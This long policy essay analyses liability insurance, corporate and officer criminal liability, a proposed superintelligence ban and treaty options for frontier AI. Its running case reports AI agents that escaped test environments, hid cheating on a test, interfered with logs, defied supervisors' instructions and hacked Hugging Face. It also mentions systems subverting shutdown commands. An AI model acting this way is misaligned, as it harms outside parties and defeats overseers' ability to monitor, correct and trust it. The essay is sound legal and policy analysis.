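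Tankers spilled far less oil in American waters in the years that followed. Double hulls cannot explain much of the early fall, because owners could phase out single-hulled ships gradually between 1995 and 2015. In *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a committee of the US National Research Council gave more credit to owners' awareness of what a spill could cost them. It also credited closer inspections by port authorities and by the companies that hired the ships.

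Double hulls did more to reduce oil spills in later years. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduced the oil spilled in an accident by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. Their estimate covers only the size of a spill after an accident, while liability could also have made accidents less frequent.

This is weaker evidence than the fuel tank study that liability reduces accidents. The Act applied to all tankers visiting American ports, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Congress also acted just after an exceptionally large spill, so less oil would probably have been spilled in the following years anyway. Worldwide, large tanker spills had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine a year in the 1980s.

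It was also unclear whether anyone would sell the cover the Act required. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships refused to provide the guarantees, and shipowners warned that oil deliveries might stop. New specialist companies sold the guarantees before the December 1994 deadline, and deliveries continued. This is mildly reassuring about Trout's fear that an AI mandate could halt development, although those companies could study decades of spills before setting a price.

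### Doctors and drivers

Both Texas and Michigan made companies arrange the money before any accident. Evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful is less encouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues, covered 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face a greater risk of liability. Of the 20 studies that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and 5 found limited evidence of one. The reviewers concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

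Many of these studies relied on laws that limited damages but still let patients sue, so they may be weak evidence of what would happen if liability disappeared. Zabinski and Black later compared states that had introduced damage caps with states that had not, and found that preventable hospital injuries became more common after the caps. The evidence on medical liability is therefore mixed, though most of it suggests a small effect or none.

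American malpractice law gives doctors only a weak financial incentive to take care. Their insurers usually pay the damages and set premiums more by specialty and location than by a doctor's own record. Victims also seldom sue. Researchers who examined New York hospital records from 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. An AI liability law would have the same weakness if most victims, like Hugging Face, chose not to sue.

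Requiring insurance can increase harm. Cohen and Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that compulsory car insurance led to more traffic deaths, because insured drivers took less care. Insurers at the time could see drivers' accidents and convictions but not how carefully they drove. An AI insurer that could not inspect a developer's test environment would have the same difficulty judging how careful the developer was.

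### Who made nuclear power safer

American nuclear power has become much safer since the Three Mile Island accident. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, but by the late 1990s it had one or fewer. Supporters of AI insurance often cite this industry, but no study separates the contribution of insurers from those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. All three dealt with the same plants at the same time.

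The timing suggests that insurers were not the main cause of the improvements. They had insured reactors and inspected plants since the late 1950s, yet the largest improvements came after 1979. By then the commission was demanding better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and was placing its own inspectors at plants full time. The industry also founded its inspection body in 1979. Insurers probably contributed most by strengthening that body, since the mutual that insured the plants would cover only the body's members.

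The inspection body also depended on the regulator. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the inspection body repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The owner did little until 1987, when the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Rees concludes that the industry's self-regulation worked partly because the regulator could step in when it failed.

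Plant owners also had a commercial reason to improve safety, because an idle reactor earns nothing. Utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compares those reactors with the ones the utilities kept, and reports that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. Reliable equipment and well-trained staff made the plants safer and more profitable. Frontier AI developers have less of this incentive, because a better-sealed test environment does not make a model more useful to customers.

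Japan made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit and required them to carry insurance, but its regulator was much weaker. The owner of the Fukushima plant had not adequately protected it against the 2011 tsunami. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. This is only one disaster, but it suggests that insurance does not make up for a weak regulator.

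The regulator and the inspection body probably deserve most of the credit for the nuclear safety record, though insurers helped. The record is therefore better evidence for combining insurance with close public supervision than for relying on insurers in place of that supervision.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Companies have been able to insure against hacking since the late 1990s, and supporters of this insurance long predicted that insurers would make their customers more secure. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers did not do so and that AI insurance would probably fail for similar reasons.

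Poor information may limit how much cyber insurance reduces attacks. Insurers have relied heavily on questionnaires, which customers may answer wrongly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication on its servers, but the insurer learned after the attack that only the firewall had it. Even with accurate answers, insurers struggle to set premiums, because they have limited data on which precautions prevent attacks, and attackers keep changing their methods.

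Competition also weakened insurers' conditions, because an insurer that demanded expensive security could lose the customer to a rival that asked for less. Many insurers became stricter only after a wave of ransomware claims around 2020, when they raised prices and asked about backups and authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff see little sign that insurance has made companies much harder to hack.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, attributes the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' worries in the 2010s, but shows no data. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims. It found fewer incidents at companies that used automated tools to lock down their systems' settings, and a much weaker link between multi-factor authentication and fewer incidents. Insurers can therefore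 use claims to learn which precautions work, though they had strongly promoted one that seemed less effective than others.

Neither side has a study like the one on fuel tanks. Companies chose whether to buy cyber insurance, and those that bought it may have been more careful, or more worried, than those that did not. Schwarcz and Wolff rely mainly on how insurers behave rather than comparing breaches at similar companies with and without cover. They make a strong case that insurers did little to inspect or improve security, but they cannot show how many attacks would have happened without insurance.

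In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and in some respects worse ones. Insurers have even fewer past losses to study, experts disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, and a new version of a model can make earlier tests useless. The paper contrasts two California bills. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made some AI companies liable for harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, focuses on transparency rather than liability.

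Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies, which supports Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. An insurer has no reason to reduce a risk it excludes. But these exclusions affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they are weaker evidence of what insurers would do under a mandate for frontier developers.

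### How far a mandate would differ

An employee of an AI insurance company wrote a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, which the Institute for Law & AI published. The author accepts that insurers might merely help customers avoid liability, and says the outcome depends on how the market develops.

Trout, who works for the same company, proposes an insurance mandate that would avoid several weaknesses of cyber insurance. A developer that disliked the insurer's conditions could not go without cover, and if all developers belonged to one mutual, it could not turn to a more lenient insurer either. With only a few customers and very large policies, the insurer could also afford thorough inspections.

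Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would not solve the shortage of data. An insurer with only a few customers can inspect them more easily, but it has fewer claims from which to estimate risk. Michigan's insurers could learn which tanks leaked by comparing thousands of sites, but an insurer of five AI developers could go years without a large claim. It would have to rely on engineers' judgement, as nuclear insurers do.

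The Texas result also complicates Trout's argument for large policies. Small bonds spread across thousands of producers still reduced harm because insurers could identify the worst firms from their past records, and most of those firms' production then moved to safer companies. An insurer of frontier AI developers would have much less evidence for ranking them, and if it rejected one, its work might move to a rival that was no safer.

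| Industry | Insured parties | Losses | Technology | Agreed safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Thousands of firms | Frequent, mostly small | Changes slowly | State rules on wells and water |
| Fuel tanks | Thousands of owners | Frequent, about $125,000 each | Changes slowly | Federal rules on tanks and leak detection |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen owners at most | Very rare, possibly huge | Changes slowly | Detailed federal rules |
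| Cyber insurance | Businesses of every size | Frequent, sometimes linked | Changes quickly | Several voluntary standards |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Few so far, possibly huge | Changes very quickly | Few, and experts disagree |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power, which also has few firms and very large possible losses. These features make inspection worthwhile, but it is hardest to tell what insurers achieved in nuclear power. The clearest measured benefits come from fuel tanks and oil wells, which had frequent small losses, stable technology and existing government standards, all of which frontier AI lacks.

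Like those industries, AI can also harm people who never did business with the company responsible. Leaking tanks and abandoned wells often harm neighbours, and OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm such outsiders.

Developers could help insurers estimate risk by reporting small failures, such as agents escaping from tests. Rust can cause both small and large leaks, so a tank's history helps predict future leaks. Reports of escapes would help predict catastrophes only if the same faults could cause both, which nobody has yet established, and only if developers reported honestly. Tank owners had to report even a suspected leak within a day or risk a heavy fine. Without a similar rule, AI insurers would depend largely on what developers chose to tell them, as cyber insurers have depended on what their customers told them.

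## Criminal liability for companies and their officers

A court cannot collect more in criminal fines or damages than a developer owns, but it can imprison officers regardless of wealth. An officer of a nearly bankrupt start-up can face as long a sentence as an officer of Google, and neither can insure against prison. Prison could also deter the short-sighted manager in the earlier example, who ignored damages that would fall due after she left, because prosecutors can still charge her after she changes jobs.

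Prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim does not sue. Hugging Face had good commercial reasons not to sue OpenAI, but a state could have prosecuted at public expense if a suitable crime had existed. But prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

A conviction can also put a company under a court's supervision, though this does not always make it safer. In 2017 a federal judge placed Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, on five years' probation over a pipeline explosion that had killed eight people. The next year, one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, for which the maximum fine was about $3.5 million in total, and no executive faced charges.

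### Convicting a company for what its AI system did

A company has no mind of its own, so courts look for mens rea in an employee and attribute it to the company. American federal courts do this through *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* traces the rule to *New York Central v. United States* (1909), in which a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The Supreme Court rejected the railway's argument that it should not be criminally liable for its employees' acts.

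The English rule is narrower, although Parliament has recently widened it. According to Slabe, a company is guilty only if the offender is a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. Suppose a junior engineer, hoping to help the company, deliberately sent an AI agent to break into a rival's servers. The company would be guilty under the American rule, but under the English rule only if a senior manager was also involved.

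Neither rule fits the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has identified an employee who intended it, and the law does not treat an AI system as an employee or a manager. The federal hacking statute also requires proof of knowledge, which would hinder a prosecutor as much as a civil claimant.

Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Even recklessness is hard to prove against a manufacturer. Just Security describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto car killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company.

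The evidence was stronger in *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened or attacked people and animals in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had told Knoller to muzzle or train them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and California's Supreme Court later held that the crime requires a defendant to be aware that they are endangering another person's life.

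OpenAI had warnings too, since its models had broken out of test environments before July. But a prosecutor would need to show that particular people understood the danger and went ahead anyway, and the company may have overlooked the warnings. With each new incident, it becomes harder to argue that the danger was overlooked.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, proposes that a company could be criminally liable even if no employee is guilty. As Slabe summarises the proposal, an AI system's conduct should count as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. A court would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

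Some of the evidence from July would suit this approach. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Similar messages between employees would be strong evidence of intent.

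Other evidence weighs against holding OpenAI criminally liable. About 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents it had launched joined the attack, and a court would have to decide whether that 7% represented the company. It is also doubtful that the attack benefited OpenAI, because agents that cheat on a test give the company false results. Keith reported that participants in an October 2026 panel warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer just because its agent had broken the law.

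Slabe calls Diamantis's proposal elegant but objects that it ignores precautions. Under respondeat superior, a company with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none. He also expects patterns of AI conduct to be difficult and expensive to prove.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would hold the company criminally liable for its own failure to prevent the harm. His model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

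Section 199 still depends on a human fraudster. Slabe's offence would not require anyone to have committed a crime or intended a benefit. The prosecution would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally

The company could avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm. Slabe wants the burden of proof to fall on the company because it has the evidence.

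The burden of proof would decide some cases. Suppose the evidence leaves jurors thinking there is a 60% chance that the precautions were inadequate. If the prosecution had to prove inadequacy beyond reasonable doubt, the jurors would have to acquit. Under Slabe's offence they would convict, because the company had not shown that its precautions were probably reasonable. American developers would challenge this in court, arguing that carelessness is really an element of the crime. The Supreme Court lets legislatures make defendants prove a defence, but not disprove an element.

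Slabe's offence could not apply to the July attack, since the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If the same kind of attack happened after enactment, prosecutors could easily prove that OpenAI had developed the agents and used them internally. Whether they could prove enough harm would depend on the threshold, which Slabe leaves to the legislature. The attack would not reach the ARCH Act's figure of $1 billion in property damage, but it would probably reach a threshold of $1 million.

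OpenAI would then have to defend its safeguards. It could say that nobody had expected isolated agents to find one another and cooperate, and that Anthropic and Meta had also misjudged their test environments. That defence would be difficult because OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

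| Approach | What prosecutors must prove | Do good safeguards prevent a conviction? | Likely result in a case like Hugging Face's |
|---|---|---|---|
| American respondeat superior | An employee's crime, within the job and partly for the company's benefit | No | Acquittal, unless they find a guilty employee |
| English senior-manager rule | A senior manager's crime, within their authority | No | Acquittal, unless they find a guilty senior manager |
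| Diamantis's proposal | Criminal conduct by an AI system the company controls and benefits from, with an inferred state of mind | No | Uncertain, because benefit and intent are both in dispute |
| Slabe's offence | Harm above the threshold, from a system the company developed and deployed | Yes, if the company proves they were reasonable | Depends on the threshold and on OpenAI's evidence of care |

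Slabe describes his proposed offence as, in substance, negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed. It therefore shares negligence's main weakness, which is that a developer gains nothing from looking for precautions nobody expects. Slabe rejects strict liability for this crime because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. American courts also presume that crimes with severe penalties require fault. Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the Senate to consider strict liability where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

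Slabe's offence would also change the law on crimes by users. At present, a developer is guilty of aiding a crime only if it intended the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two federal prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after federal agencies had warned it about the trade, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The Justice Department dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial.

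A general-purpose model is much more like FedEx's delivery service than like Backpage. In August 2025 the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Under Slabe's offence, a developer whose model materially helped a user cause serious harm would have to prove that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A developer that had flagged the user as dangerous and then restored the account would have trouble proving that.

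### Convicting the officers

When a court fines a company, shareholders bear much of the cost, and the executives who took the risk may keep their jobs and bonuses. American law already allows prosecutors to charge senior officers for some violations they neither committed nor knew about. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the president of a small drug company had taken no part in shipping its mislabelled drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, had left sanitation to subordinates, and inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. The Court upheld both convictions because the men had the authority to prevent the violations. An officer has a defence if he can show that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

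A similar law for frontier AI could make a chief executive guilty if agents escaped from a test, because he had the authority to demand a better test environment. If he argued that nobody knew how to contain the agents, prosecutors could answer that he could have cancelled the test.

Both presidents paid only small fines, $500 for Dotterweich and $250 for Park. Courts are willing to convict without personal fault partly because the penalties are light. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two executives of an egg producer that had caused a salmonella outbreak, but even those short sentences divided the judges. A legislature that wanted to send AI executives to prison for many years would probably have to require proof of recklessness or at least serious negligence.

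Workplace manslaughter laws do require negligence, and they allow much longer sentences. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of such offences, which exposed employers to fines in the tens of millions of dollars and officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence caused a death at work. A comparable AI offence would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, but a legislature could define the offence to include serious damage to hospitals or power grids.

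It is easier to connect an officer to a death in a small business than in a large one. The owner of a small company may have given the dangerous order himself, whereas at a frontier developer, the decision to run a test could involve researchers, engineers, a safety team and several layers of management. Don Blankenship, who ran the American coal company Massey Energy, is one of the few executives of a large company to go to prison over safety. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. Blankenship had received frequent reports on the mine's safety violations, but the jury acquitted him of the most serious charges, and he served a one-year sentence for conspiring to break safety rules.

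A law can make responsibility clearer by requiring each developer to name an officer who approves every major training run and test. Prosecutors would no longer have to work out who was in charge. The officer would need the power to stop the work, or the company could appoint someone junior to take the blame.

### Making it a crime to build superintelligence

An offence that applies only after harm has occurred would come too late if the harm were human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead make it a crime to build the most dangerous systems, whether or not they hurt anyone. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026, would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

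Individuals who tried to violate or get around these limits could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Sanders's office described the bill as forthcoming, and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out, so the final terms could differ from the summary.

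*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

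Under American constitutional law, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The first definition could be challenged on these grounds because it does not specify whether a system must match an average person or a leading expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. Just Security notes that AI systems already outperform people in some specialised tasks, including coding. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale are superintelligent, while a developer could point to ordinary tasks that the same models do badly.

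The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses different wording, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and adding those with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The difference between matching and surpassing human intelligence could decide whether a particular model is legal. A fairly weak model could also be illegal if it can subvert a shutdown command, since a system can learn to evade one particular command without being generally intelligent.

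Even with a precise definition, a developer might not know in advance whether it was about to break the law. Developers can estimate a model's average performance before training it, but particular abilities sometimes surprise them. A company could start a training run expecting a legal model and discover afterwards that it had built an illegal one. Under the clause on easy modification, a model could also be legal when released and become illegal once an outside researcher found an easy way to improve it.

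The developer's state of mind would probably become the main issue at trial. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man who owned an unregistered machine gun said he had not known that it could fire automatically, and the Supreme Court required the government to prove that he knew. If courts read the Sanders–Casar bill the same way, a developer that had honestly misjudged its model would be innocent. The summary's wording supports this reading, because it sets penalties for anyone who "attempts" to violate the ban, and an attempt normally requires intent.

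A knowledge requirement protects honest developers, but it also gives developers a reason not to test their models. A company that never tested whether its model could take over a government's computers could say it did not know the model was capable of this. Courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but they require proof that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it.

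Congress could avoid most of these problems by making it a crime to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power without a licence. A developer can calculate the computing power before training starts. The agency the bill would create could decide which projects to license, and a developer could ask for a decision before spending its money. Such a rule would forbid some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones that use little computing power, but nobody would go to prison for failing to predict what a model could do. The bill's temporary pause on advanced development could work this way if the final text defined "advanced" by computing power.

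Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the severity of the sentence better than it supports the bill's definition of what it forbids. Someone who helps build a nuclear weapon usually knows what it is supposed to do. But frontier developers pursue general improvements in models, and the same training run could produce a useful assistant or a system that the bill forbids.

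Forced dissolution has problems of its own. It would stop a company's research, but the employees could find other jobs and someone could still hold copies of the model. This is presumably why the bill would also have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Dissolving a company could also leave its victims competing for the remaining assets, as Character's claimants are. Prosecutors may hesitate to dissolve a company that hospitals and banks depend on, and the penalty will not deter a developer that expects them to hesitate.

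### The Senate hearing and Arizona's investigation

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties said they wanted civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, according to Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that companies should not be able to escape responsibility for their products by calling them out of control, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency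 After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Its "reason to know" test for developers would apply to both criminal and civil liability. According to MeriTalk, the bill would also apply parts of the federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time".

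OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so prosecutors could easily show that the company had reason to know they could hack. The dispute would be about the company's safeguards, as it would be under Slabe's offence. The words "reason to know" would allow a conviction for carelessness, which is unusual for a crime that can lead to prison. Under the rule for operators, a court would probably have to look for recklessness in the people who ran the agent, because an agent has no state of mind.

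The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed it. The law firm warned businesses using agents that, while Congress considers making them liable, a major supplier's new commercial terms also make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract can determine which company pays civil damages, but it cannot transfer criminal guilt.

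Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said on 18 November that she had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks, NDTV reports. Her office is examining whether companies are violating state law on an ongoing basis. She had announced no charges, and the investigation may end without any.

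Existing Arizona law may suit this case better than federal law. The state's criminal code makes it an offence to recklessly disrupt computer services without authority, and allows a court to convict a company for conduct that its directors or senior managers "recklessly tolerated". After the publicity about Hugging Face, an executive who left similar tests running could not easily claim to be unaware of the danger. Mayes would still have to prove that a particular company's agents entered the banks' systems and that its directors or senior managers tolerated the risk. If the agents looked around without disrupting anything, the recklessness offence might not apply.

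### How much criminal penalties deter

The deterrent effect of a criminal penalty depends on how severe it is and how likely it is to be imposed. If there is a 1% chance of a serious accident, a 5% chance that prosecutors would then convict the responsible officer, and a ten-year sentence, the officer's expected time in prison is less than two days. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction would raise it to just under four days, but doubling the chance of conviction would probably deter more. In a 2013 review of research on crime in general, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters people than that longer sentences do.

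Companies are harder to study because nobody knows how many corporate crimes go undetected. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found little sign that laws or punishment alone reduced corporate offending. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, reduced it most consistently. Most of these studies concerned familiar offences such as pollution and fraud, so they are only indirect evidence about AI developers. They suggest that a criminal offence would work better alongside a regulator that inspects companies than in place of one.

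Courts seldom convict companies. The US Sentencing Commission counted 4,946 organisations sentenced in federal courts from 1992 to 2021, about 165 a year in a country with millions of companies. Most of those sentenced had fewer than 50 employees, and only 11 received credit at sentencing for an effective compliance programme. This may be because good programmes prevent crime, because prosecutors tend not to charge companies that have them, or because few companies have a programme a court would accept as effective.

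British experience with failure-to-prevent offences is similar. The first jury to consider the "adequate procedures" defence in the UK's bribery law convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, in 2018. The company had stopped trading and had no money, so the judge imposed no punishment. Rolls-Royce settled bribery allegations in 2017 by agreeing to pay £497 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charges as long as the company meets certain conditions. In 2019 prosecutors closed their investigation of individuals without charging anyone.

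American prosecutors often make similar agreements with large companies, partly because they fear destroying them. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its audits of Enron, and the firm collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. But Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors could probably charge large AI developers more often without destroying them, although the companies Markoff studied mostly had businesses that could continue under supervision.

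Slabe accepts that the kind of offence he proposes rarely produces convictions. He wants to change how companies behave before an accident, and rare convictions might still do this if executives greatly fear prison and disgrace. The number of prosecutions therefore understates the effect of a criminal law, though nobody can say by how much.

Prosecutors would have only a few frontier developers to watch, but most of the evidence is on the developers' own computers. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report every escape, with inspectors who could check the records, would make detection more likely. Prosecutors could also punish a hidden escape or a false report before a catastrophe happened, without having to prove why the AI system acted as it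 did.

### Concealment, scapegoats and selective prosecution

The threat of prison could make developers even more secretive than civil liability might. In September, after its report on the July attack, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency even when an incident's importance was uncertain. Defence lawyers would advise against such openness if it could get their client convicted. In its civil suit, California already accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, KPBS reports. Those allegations are unproven, but they suggest that companies may have reasons to hide evidence even when only money is at stake.

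Legislators can reduce this problem by making concealment riskier than disclosure. American antitrust law offers immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, which gives each member a reason to report before the others do. An AI law could protect a developer that promptly reported an escape and fixed its cause, and punish one that hid an escape. The protection would need limits so that a company could not excuse a deliberate attack by reporting it. American companies also have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a court can order them to produce records, although individual officers do have that right and can refuse to testify.

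Prosecutors may also pursue the wrong person. In the Tempe crash, they charged the backup driver, who was watching a streamed programme when the car hit the pedestrian, and she later pleaded guilty. She had been careless, but she had not designed the car or decided to rely on one person's attention as its safeguard. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the only person to stand trial in the United States was one of the company's technical pilots, and the jury acquitted him. At a frontier developer, the equivalent might be the engineer who configured the test environment. Making senior officers responsible, as in *Park*, reduces this danger, but requiring proof of personal intent increases it, because the clearest evidence of what someone knew often concerns the people who did the work.

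Selective prosecution is harder to prevent. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models, yet OpenAI faces most of the state lawsuits and complains that California has singled it out. States have respectable reasons to concentrate on the company whose agents did the most damage. But most state attorneys general are elected, and charging a famous company brings them publicity. A vague offence also makes it easier to choose a target first and find a violation afterwards. American courts rarely dismiss a case for selective prosecution, because the defendant has to show that prosecutors spared others in the same position and acted from an improper motive, such as race or religion.

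Clear thresholds for harm or computing power would give prosecutors less discretion. A legislature could also require a senior official to approve each prosecution, as the UK does under its bribery law. That would protect companies from an ambitious local prosecutor, but it would not help if the official had political reasons to prosecute a company or spare it. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so even if Congress managed to enact a federal offence, it might go unused during his administration while states prosecuted the same developers under their own laws.

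## How a treaty would restrain developers

A president who opposes AI regulation can decline to prosecute a federal offence. If a treaty required the United States to enforce it, other governments could object, impose sanctions or stop meeting their own obligations. But the treaty would still restrain OpenAI or Google only through domestic law.

### From a promise between states to a duty on a company

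Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model without a licence. Each country would need a licensing system and a law making unlicensed training above that limit a crime. Each would also let the other inspect its data centres. If a company broke the law, its own government would prosecute it, and if that government failed to act, the other could retaliate.

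The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, already works like this. Article VII, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states. This includes "enacting penal legislation". Members must also apply these laws to their citizens abroad, so a chemist cannot escape them by moving to another country. They must report the laws to the international body that runs the convention.

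According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, penal legislation can involve either criminal or administrative sanctions. An AI treaty that required "penal legislation" would therefore let one country imprison executives while another only fined companies or withdrew their licences. Developers might then prefer the second country, unless the treaty set minimum penalties.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its main implementing law until October 1998. For those 18 months, it had a duty to other members that it had not fully imposed on its own companies. Courts can also narrow such a law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the law to a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, because it doubted that Congress had meant to cover an ordinary local assault. An AI treaty's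 effect on developers would likewise depend on how clearly each country drafted its own statute.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, believes that building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four of its researchers, contains a detailed model treaty with commentary on each article. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI systems.

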